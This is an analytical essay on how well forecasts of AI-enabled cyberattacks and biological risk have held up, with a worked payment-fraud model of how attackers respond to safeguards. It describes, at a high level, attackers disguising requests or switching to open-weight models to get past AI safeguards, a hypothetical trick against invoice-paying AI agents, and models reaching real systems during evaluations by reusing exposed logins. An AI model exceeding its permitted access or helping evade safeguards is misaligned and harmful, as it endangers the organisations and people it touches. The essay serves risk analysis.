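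In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform both hacking and defence: "The timeline is not years, it is months." At the start of November, experts had still seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of fixes.

The NCSC reported on 24 November that there had been "a marked rise" in attacks since September. Anyone who had scored its June warning in early November would have found no sign of the attacks, though by the agency's later account they had been increasing for about two months. Victims take time to notice and report an attack, so a forecast of attacks can look wrong for a while after it has come true.

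Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using programs that direct an AI model through an attack. These programs were originally written for security professionals who test an organisation's defences. The most prominent one, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Such programs search exhaustively and learn from each failure immediately. In minutes, they can find a forgotten digital key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

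They are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least until someone writes a stealthier one. The NCSC added that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This is close to what the NCSC had forecast in May 2025. The NCSC was almost certain that most groups outside the leading states would use or adapt existing AI models. It also thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on AI models and commercial security-testing tools, then sell the result as a service. By autumn 2026 attackers had turned testing tools to their own use, and illegal resellers were selling access to AI models, though not necessarily a complete hacking service.

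The evidence for the rise is limited. Martin's article gives no figures, so "marked" could mean a fifth more attacks or five times as many. The agency is also checking its own forecast, and it relies on incidents that somebody recognised as AI-assisted. AI use is easier to recognise when the tools are noisy, so the count might miss a careful attacker who used AI quietly.

### When a model passes the test

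The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026) is about AI models that had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network. This result is evidence of what a model can do when its testers tell it to attack, but it isn't evidence that any attacker has used a model to do the same to a real organisation.

In May 2025, the agency called the "development" of fully automated advanced attacks unlikely. If a demonstration in a test counts as development, that forecast may already have failed. If the agency meant attacks on real victims, which is the more natural reading in a threat assessment, the forecast has held so far. The espionage campaign was advanced but not fully automated. Some of the autumn attacks may have run with very little human help, but they relied on familiar weaknesses.

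Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These incidents don't count as attacks by adversaries, because no outsider was trying to break in. But they make it harder to dismiss test results on the grounds that test networks are artificial.

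| Judgement | Made | Stated likelihood | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | January 2024 | Almost certain | Open, and may stay so |
| Attackers achieve advanced uses before 2025 | January 2024 | Unlikely | Held: no case is publicly known |
| Sophisticated use will require expertise, resources and good training data | January 2024 | Highly likely | Held on expertise, failed on training data |
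| AI will give little help in moving inside networks | January 2024 | None given | Failed, on the evidence of one campaign |
| AI will mainly improve existing methods | May 2025 | Highly likely | Held so far |
| Finding and exploiting flaws will be AI's most significant use | May 2025 | Highly likely | Held so far |
| AI will increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes | May 2025 | Almost certain | Held, by the agency's own account |
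| Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | May 2025 | Unlikely | Open: no real case is publicly known |

The judgement about existing methods has the best support. According to Constantin, 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: through an internet-facing application, a remote-access service, a phishing message or a valid account.

The forecasts for the two "unlikely" events are weaker evidence of skill. If each event had a 30% chance, there was a 49% chance that neither would happen. A forecaster who had given each a 5% chance would have looked just as good.

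### Projections to 2028

In autumn 2026 the NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and its annual review. The most widely reported judgement is that attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states "will routinely use AI cyber to achieve their geopolitical goals" by then. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, about a lecture by the agency's head, adds that attackers are likely to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology across that infrastructure on a large scale.

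All of these forecasts are still unresolved, and the ransomware judgement will be hard to score. "By 2028" could mean before the year begins, 14 months after publication, or before it ends, 26 months after. In *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the Straits Times evidently took it to mean something in between. "AI-powered malware" could mean a program that AI helped to write or one that uses an AI model while it runs, and the victim may be unable to tell which.

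A failed attack could also count. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's power grid in December 2025 that could have left 500,000 people without electricity. Even so, the judgement is far more precise than the 2004 experts' forecast of a "devastating attack".

Much of that precision was lost in news headlines that Britain "will face" such attacks or "must expect" one. The agency had left a 10–20% chance that the ransomware attack won't happen, and if it doesn't, many people will conclude that the agency was wrong. Horne was also imprecise when launching the review, warning of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't on the agency's scale, so readers can't tell how likely Horne thought the rise was.

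The ransomware judgement may also describe the smaller part of the danger, because ransomware is mostly a criminal business and Horne attributes three quarters of attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states. The forecast that uses the word "routinely" is vaguer, but it concerns those states.

### What the 2018 report expected

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2018), by Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors, discussed criminals, terrorists and governments as possible attackers. It covered techniques that already existed, at least in research, or seemed plausible within five years. It gave no probabilities, so its accuracy can only be judged loosely.

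Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and so more common, and to make some new ones possible. They were right that governments would use AI for surveillance and that people would fake video for political ends. The best-known fake video from those five years, released in March 2022, showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude, viewers quickly recognised it as fake, and it had little effect.

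Personalised phishing took longer. In 2016, researchers built a program that wrote tailored tweets to get people to click on a link. But criminals had little need for such tools while ordinary phishing worked. Most reports of them using AI to write messages date from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, near the end of the five years. In January 2024, the NCSC reported that every type of attacker was already using AI to some degree.

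The forecasts of physical attacks fared worst. In one of the report's scenarios, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb enters a finance ministry, recognises the minister's face and explodes. Nothing much like that happened in the following five years, and terrorists who want to kill a politician have simpler ways to try.

Brundage and colleagues also expected AI-assisted attacks to be finely targeted and hard to attribute. The espionage campaign was targeted, but Anthropic could identify the group, partly because it had used a model running on Anthropic's own systems. The attacks of autumn 2026 were nearly indiscriminate. The attackers could try every weakness they could think of and didn't much mind being noticed. Attribution may yet become harder, because nobody keeps records of what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

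### Misjudged attackers or misjudged AI?

The NCSC's clearest errors were about AI. It described the attackers fairly well, with capable states first to make advanced use of the technology and others following with whatever they could buy or adapt. In January 2024 it knew that attackers could use public models for simple jobs such as tailored phishing instead of building their own, but it underestimated how soon they could also use them to break into networks. Once general models could do that, the shortage of training data no longer held attackers back.

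The 2018 report's errors were more evenly divided between mistakes about AI and mistakes about what attackers would choose to do. It did not predict that attackers would soon be able to use a general-purpose chatbot instead of building a special program for each task. With the robot bomb, and to some extent with phishing, the technique was available or nearly so, but attackers preferred something simpler.

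The timing of the autumn 2026 attacks suggests that price still matters as much as capability. In September 2025, a state group's espionage campaign used one of the best commercial models to do most of the hacking, but the NCSC dates the general rise in attacks to a year later. The NCSC attributes the low cost of the newer attacks largely to ready-made tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. A year is at the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. This could be a coincidence, but a forecaster in late 2025 who added that lag to the date of the espionage campaign would have come close to the right month.

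## Writing attackers into an AI forecast, step by step

A forecaster can ask how soon criminals will get a cheap, capable model, and other questions like it, without much extra work. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Name who would gain from an attack and what they would get.
2. Check whether the attack pays now, and whether it would pay if nearly everyone used the technology.
3. List the attackers' cheapest responses to each safeguard, including switching to another AI model.
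4. List the defenders' replies and how long each would take.
5. Forecast each stage separately, then combine the results.
6. Choose early signs to watch.
7. Set a date for revising the forecast.

### From 110 incidents to 300

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year to break into small companies' email and redirect their payments. One attempt in a hundred succeeds, which gives 100 incidents a year. A new AI model would double an attacker's chance of success, but its safeguards stop 90% of attackers from using it. The other 10% make 1,000 attempts and succeed 20 times, while the blocked attackers make 9,000 attempts and succeed 90 times, so the static forecast is 110 incidents a year.

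The people who gain are criminals who want money. Say a success is worth $5,000 to them and an attempt costs $40, including the risk of punishment. At a 1% success rate, the average attempt brings in $50, for a profit of $10. At 2%, it brings in $100, for a profit of $60. Blocked attackers therefore have a strong reason to get around the safeguards, and the higher profit will attract newcomers.

The same check can reveal attacks that nobody makes yet. Suppose 2,000 companies let an AI agent pay their invoices, and a way of tricking the agent would cost $100,000 to develop and bring in an average of $10 per company. The attack would lose $80,000 today, break even at 10,000 companies and make $9.9 million at a million companies. It needs a separate forecast because the 10,000 attempts in the data don't include it.

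Blocked attackers could disguise their requests to the model or buy resold access to it. If a good enough open-weight model exists, downloading it is probably cheaper. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and other widely available products, and there is little reason to expect criminals to differ. If the open-weight model is as good as the new one, attackers succeed 2% of the time whichever they use. If attempts also rise by half, to 15,000, there will be 300 incidents.

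Defenders then protect 60% of companies, perhaps by getting them to phone a supplier before changing its bank details. An attack on a protected company succeeds only 0.5% of the time. If attackers choose companies at random, 9,000 attempts hit protected companies and succeed 45 times, and 6,000 hit the others and succeed 120 times. That makes 165 incidents in a full year with the protection in place. If the protection takes six months to introduce, the first half of the year adds 150 incidents and the second about 83, for a total of about 233.

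An attack on a protected company now brings in $25 on average and costs $40, so attackers who can tell which companies have protection will avoid those companies. All 15,000 attempts then fall on the other 40% of companies and again cause 300 incidents. The protection still helps the companies that have it, but the others suffer 2.5 times as many incidents as they would if attackers chose at random.

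### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the last forecast, in which attackers can switch models and pick out unprotected companies.

| Change | Incidents |
|---|---|
| None | 300 |
| Blocked attackers can't switch, so no newcomers join | 110 |
| Attackers can't tell which companies have protection | 165 |
| Attempts stay at 10,000 | 200 |
| Defenders protect 80% of companies instead of 60% | 300 |
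| Safeguards stop 99% of attackers instead of 90% | 300 |

Switching makes the biggest difference because it affects both the success rate and the number of attempts. The quality of the safeguards makes no difference to attackers who have an equally good open-weight model. A developer could spend a great deal on raising the share of blocked attackers from 90% to 99%, which would lower the static forecast from 110 to 101 but leave these attackers unaffected.

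Picking out targets could matter as much as switching. If attackers can't pick out targets, the average attempt makes only $15, not much more than before the new model, and the newcomers may leave. With 10,000 attempts there would be 110 incidents, the same as in the static forecast, though for different reasons. If defenders then protected more than 80% of companies, the average attempt would lose money.

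### Turning the stages into questions

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges the number of terrorist attempts, their success rate and their severity separately, and gives a level of confidence as well. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts give a range for each quantity. For the payment fraud, the questions might look like this:

| Stage | Question | How to settle it |
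|---|---|---|
| Switching | Will an open-weight model match the new model on a named hacking test by 30 June 2027? | The test's published results. A score within two points counts as a match |
| Attempts | If so, how many attempts will a named security firm record in the next 12 months? | The firm's count, using its 2026 method. Void if it changes the method |
| Success | If so, what share of attempts on unprotected companies will succeed? | The same records. Success means that money left the company's account |
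| Protection | What share of small companies will have the protection by 30 June 2027? | A survey of 1,000 companies picked at random |
| Targeting | Once 60% of companies have protection, what share of attempts will hit the others? | The same records. About 40% means attackers choose at random |

A conditional question is void if its condition doesn't come true, so it helps to ask the opposite version too. If forecasters estimate attempts both with and without a matching open-weight model, one of their estimates can be scored.

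Conditional questions can also mislead. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that "if X happens, how likely is Y?" is a different question from "does X cause Y?" For example, if developers strengthen safeguards because attacks are rising, years with strong safeguards could have more attacks than other years, even if the safeguards work. Including the previous quarter's number of attacks in the condition removes part of this problem.

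A vaguely worded forecast can be impossible to score. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off several bombs containing chlorine, which would count only under a loose definition. The 2025 State of AI Report predicted an AI-related security incident so severe that NATO or the United Nations would convene urgently. That prediction is easier to check, as long as routine meetings don't count, but it measures how politicians react rather than how much harm an attack does.

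The forecaster then has to combine the answers. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that attackers can switch and, separately, a 50% chance that they can pick out unprotected companies. Suppose also that protection cuts the success rate of attackers without the new model by three quarters.

| | Attackers can pick targets | Attackers can't pick targets |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can switch | 300 incidents (40% chance) | 165 incidents (40% chance) |
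| Attackers can't switch | 110 incidents (10% chance) | 61 incidents (10% chance) |

The average is about 203, but none of the four outcomes is close to that, so the forecaster should publish all four.

### Early signs and revision dates

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends setting concrete, observable triggers for revising assumptions. One example is an AI system completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks. For the payment fraud, useful signs would be the test scores of open-weight models, the price of resold access and the number of companies that let an AI agent pay invoices. If that number approaches 10,000, the attack on agents is about to become profitable.

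Another useful sign is the share of attempts that hit unprotected companies. If attackers choose at random, about 80 of every 200 attempts will hit these companies, and the count would almost never exceed 110 by chance. Setting 110 as the trigger in advance prevents the forecaster from explaining away a higher count later.

The revision date should depend on whatever could overturn the forecast soonest. If open-weight models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year, a forecast that depends on that lag needs revising about every three months, and immediately after a trigger. The forecaster should also keep and score the old version, because otherwise it is easy to keep moving a deadline back, as Gates did with spam.

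### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* used several parts of this procedure. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records) estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI could do, and under others that added safeguards.

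| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a named test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do a dangerous laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

Because the virology condition named a specific test, researchers could check it. They found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030.

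The safeguards removed about nine tenths of the increase in risk. But that scenario required the most advanced models to have closed weights, so the experts were largely estimating what would happen if attackers couldn't switch to an equally good open model. This corresponds to the forecast of 110 in the payment fraud example, not the forecast of 300. The 0.4% is a fair estimate of what the whole package might achieve, but a poor guide to what one company's safeguards will achieve while others publish their models.

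The institute later asked forecasters about one stage between a test score and an attack. The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, while the others also had AI models from mid-2025, some with safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the results with the predictions of 77 forecasters.

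| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices could easily be chance, so the trial found no sign that AI helped. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated the risk if a later trial found that AI raised success from 5% to 25%, and the median of those estimates was 0.7%.

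So forecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. Asking only about the final risk would have hidden both errors, because they partly cancel out. But the models in the trial are now well over a year old, and the forecasters expected the success rate with AI to rise.

People may be poor judges of how much a piece of news will change their minds, which is a problem for conditional forecasts in general. The 2025 experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, and it had. Yet when the institute surveyed forecasters for the trial some months later, their median was still 0.3%. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the panels were different and the later definition of an outbreak also counted economic damage. The later survey also counted both accidental and deliberate releases, which mixes faults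 with attacks, and better safeguards on AI would affect the two differently.

Righetti's model separates the stages more fully. It covers lone attackers and very small groups, and multiplies estimates of how many people have the skills, how many of them would try, how many the authorities would stop and how much harm would follow. In the model, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% if AI passed two capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. Eleven outside reviewers' median estimate for the same case was 0.6%. The model includes one response by attackers, which is that AI doubles the share of less-trained people who try. It assumes defenders don't respond, so the authorities stop the same share of attackers as before.

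In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute started a dashboard of risk forecasts by four leading AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' median estimate as a 0.47% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. The estimate rose by a factor of 1.42 when each model assumed faster progress on a published index of AI capability. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models repeat their forecasts every week, far more often than a panel of experts could.

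Those weekly revisions are useful, but the conditional estimates need more caution. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that about a year ago the institute found them significantly worse on conditional ones. Researchers there think AI still trails the best human forecasters on conditional questions. A capability index also doesn't measure whether attackers can access the most capable models.

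### Ways of imagining attacks

All of these forecasts cover only attacks that somebody has thought of. In a *premortem*, people assume that a plan or forecast has gone badly wrong and work backwards to explain why. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a version for AI models, which prompts them to imagine first that the consensus forecast was too high and then that it was too low. It makes sense to do both, because people who ask only how an attack could happen will probably overstate the threat. The forecast of 165 incidents might prove too low because criminals sell lists of unprotected companies, or too high because newcomers give up when profits fall.

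The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, applies the idea to mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions, which are a big improvement on an undated warning. But they describe how the first major attack will happen, so testing them may require an attack.

In a *red-team exercise*, people play the attackers. *Dark Speculation*, by Daniel Carpenter, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2025), describes one that the RAND Corporation published in 2024. Teams of researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack, and having a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. That is direct evidence about one stage, though only for the models of the time. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would later have found a deadlier plan or another way to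 use AI.

*Threatcasting* looks further ahead. In August 2016, 25 people from government, the military, universities and industry met at West Point for two days to imagine the cyber threats of 2026. They included Bill Cheswick, who had co-written the 1994 book on firewalls. Johnson explains the method in *A Widening Attack Plain*. The participants heard from experts in seven areas, then small groups invented stories about a person in a place with a problem, partly by rolling dice. They worked backwards from each story to "gates", which the Army could control, and "flags", warning events that it couldn't control.

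The ten years are now up. In one story, attackers used internet-connected devices to disrupt an automated supply chain, which led to a dirty bomb in Manhattan. Nothing like that has happened. But the group also expected people to feed false data to AI systems, as sellers now do with planted articles, and to use AI to find and exploit weaknesses. These correct predictions are impressive for 2016, but it is impossible to say how impressive, because Johnson writes that "No single future is correct" and the participants gave no probabilities. The flags are probably the most useful part, since someone can watch for them.

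Insurers do a more disciplined version of this. The US government requires them to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and its 2024 exercise described a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, down to the wind direction. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, with one team writing detailed scenarios and separate underwriters estimating how likely and how costly each one is. The teams should be separate because people who have written a vivid scenario are badly placed to judge its odds. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) urges the government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers in the Atlanta exercise estimated what the attack would cost but not how likely it was, so the exercise is weak evidence that underwriters could estimate the odds.

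These methods clearly produce more scenarios, but whether they produce better forecasts is less clear, because none of these exercises compared its predictions with those of people who hadn't used the method. A fair test would have half of a group of forecasters do a premortem, then score everyone on the same dated questions.

### "The numbers are guesses"

Every number in the payment fraud example is invented, and many numbers in a real forecast would be little better. Righetti's 90% range for the risk with more capable AI runs from 0.15% to 13%. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that a threat model needs a robust method of testing as well as a sound theory. In USENIX's *Why Speculate?* (2015), the security researcher Dan Geer says that defenders need predictions so that their tools will be ready in time, but that the field changes too fast for anyone to predict it reliably.

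These are good reasons to distrust the total, but leaving attackers out also requires a guess. The static forecast of 110 assumes that no blocked attacker will find another model, which is less plausible than most estimates of how many will.

A rough forecast can also be good enough for a decision. Suppose an insurer will lose money if there are more than 150 incidents. In the forecaster's four outcomes, that happens only when attackers can switch models. The insurer therefore needs to know how good the open-weight model is, and it can pay someone to test that. It can make its decision without knowing whether the figure will be 165 or 300.

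### "Imagined attackers have no limits"

An attacker in a story can have unlimited money, patience and luck. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) complains that cybersecurity has had thirty years of such stories. In a 1996 RAND exercise, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson notes that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. In October 2026, *Axios* reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major attack, which they expected within six to twelve months. Lawson thinks such exercises can work as marketing, and that the press treats the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

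Lawson is right that a rehearsal isn't evidence that an attack is likely, and also accepts that planning for an attack is sensible. The companies' forecast at least has a date, so people can judge it by October 2027 if somebody first defines "major".

The procedure limits attackers by assuming that each attempt uses up some of their resources and that they choose the option that suits them best. These limits usually rule out exotic methods. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many predicted threats remain hypothetical. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage limits attackers further. Even a convincing five-step plot works only about 3% of the time if each step has an even chance of working.

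### "Publishing forecasts helps attackers"

Some details in a forecast would help attackers. In the payment fraud example, knowing that 60% of companies have protection is of little use to a criminal, but a list of those companies could raise the number of incidents from 165 to 300. Forecasters should share such lists, working attack methods and unfixed weaknesses privately with the people who can act on them. Probabilities, conditions and rules for settling questions are much safer to publish, and a forecaster can leave out the written reasoning if it would reveal too much. For example, the summaries of the biological risk forecasts are useful to governments but don't explain how to carry out an attack.

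Attackers seldom say where they got an idea, so it is hard to measure how often they learn from published forecasts. Secrecy also has drawbacks. The Defense Department classified Ware's 1970 report on computer security, so few people could read its warnings. The attackers of autumn 2026 didn't need a forecast, because they used weaknesses that were already well known.

Publishing a good forecast can also make it look wrong. Geer suggests making defences unpredictable so that attackers find it harder to choose targets. Suppose a forecast of 300 incidents persuades companies to hide whether they have protection, and 165 incidents follow. The forecast was useful, but anyone who scores it will count it as a miss unless the forecaster wrote down that it assumed attackers could tell which companies had protection.
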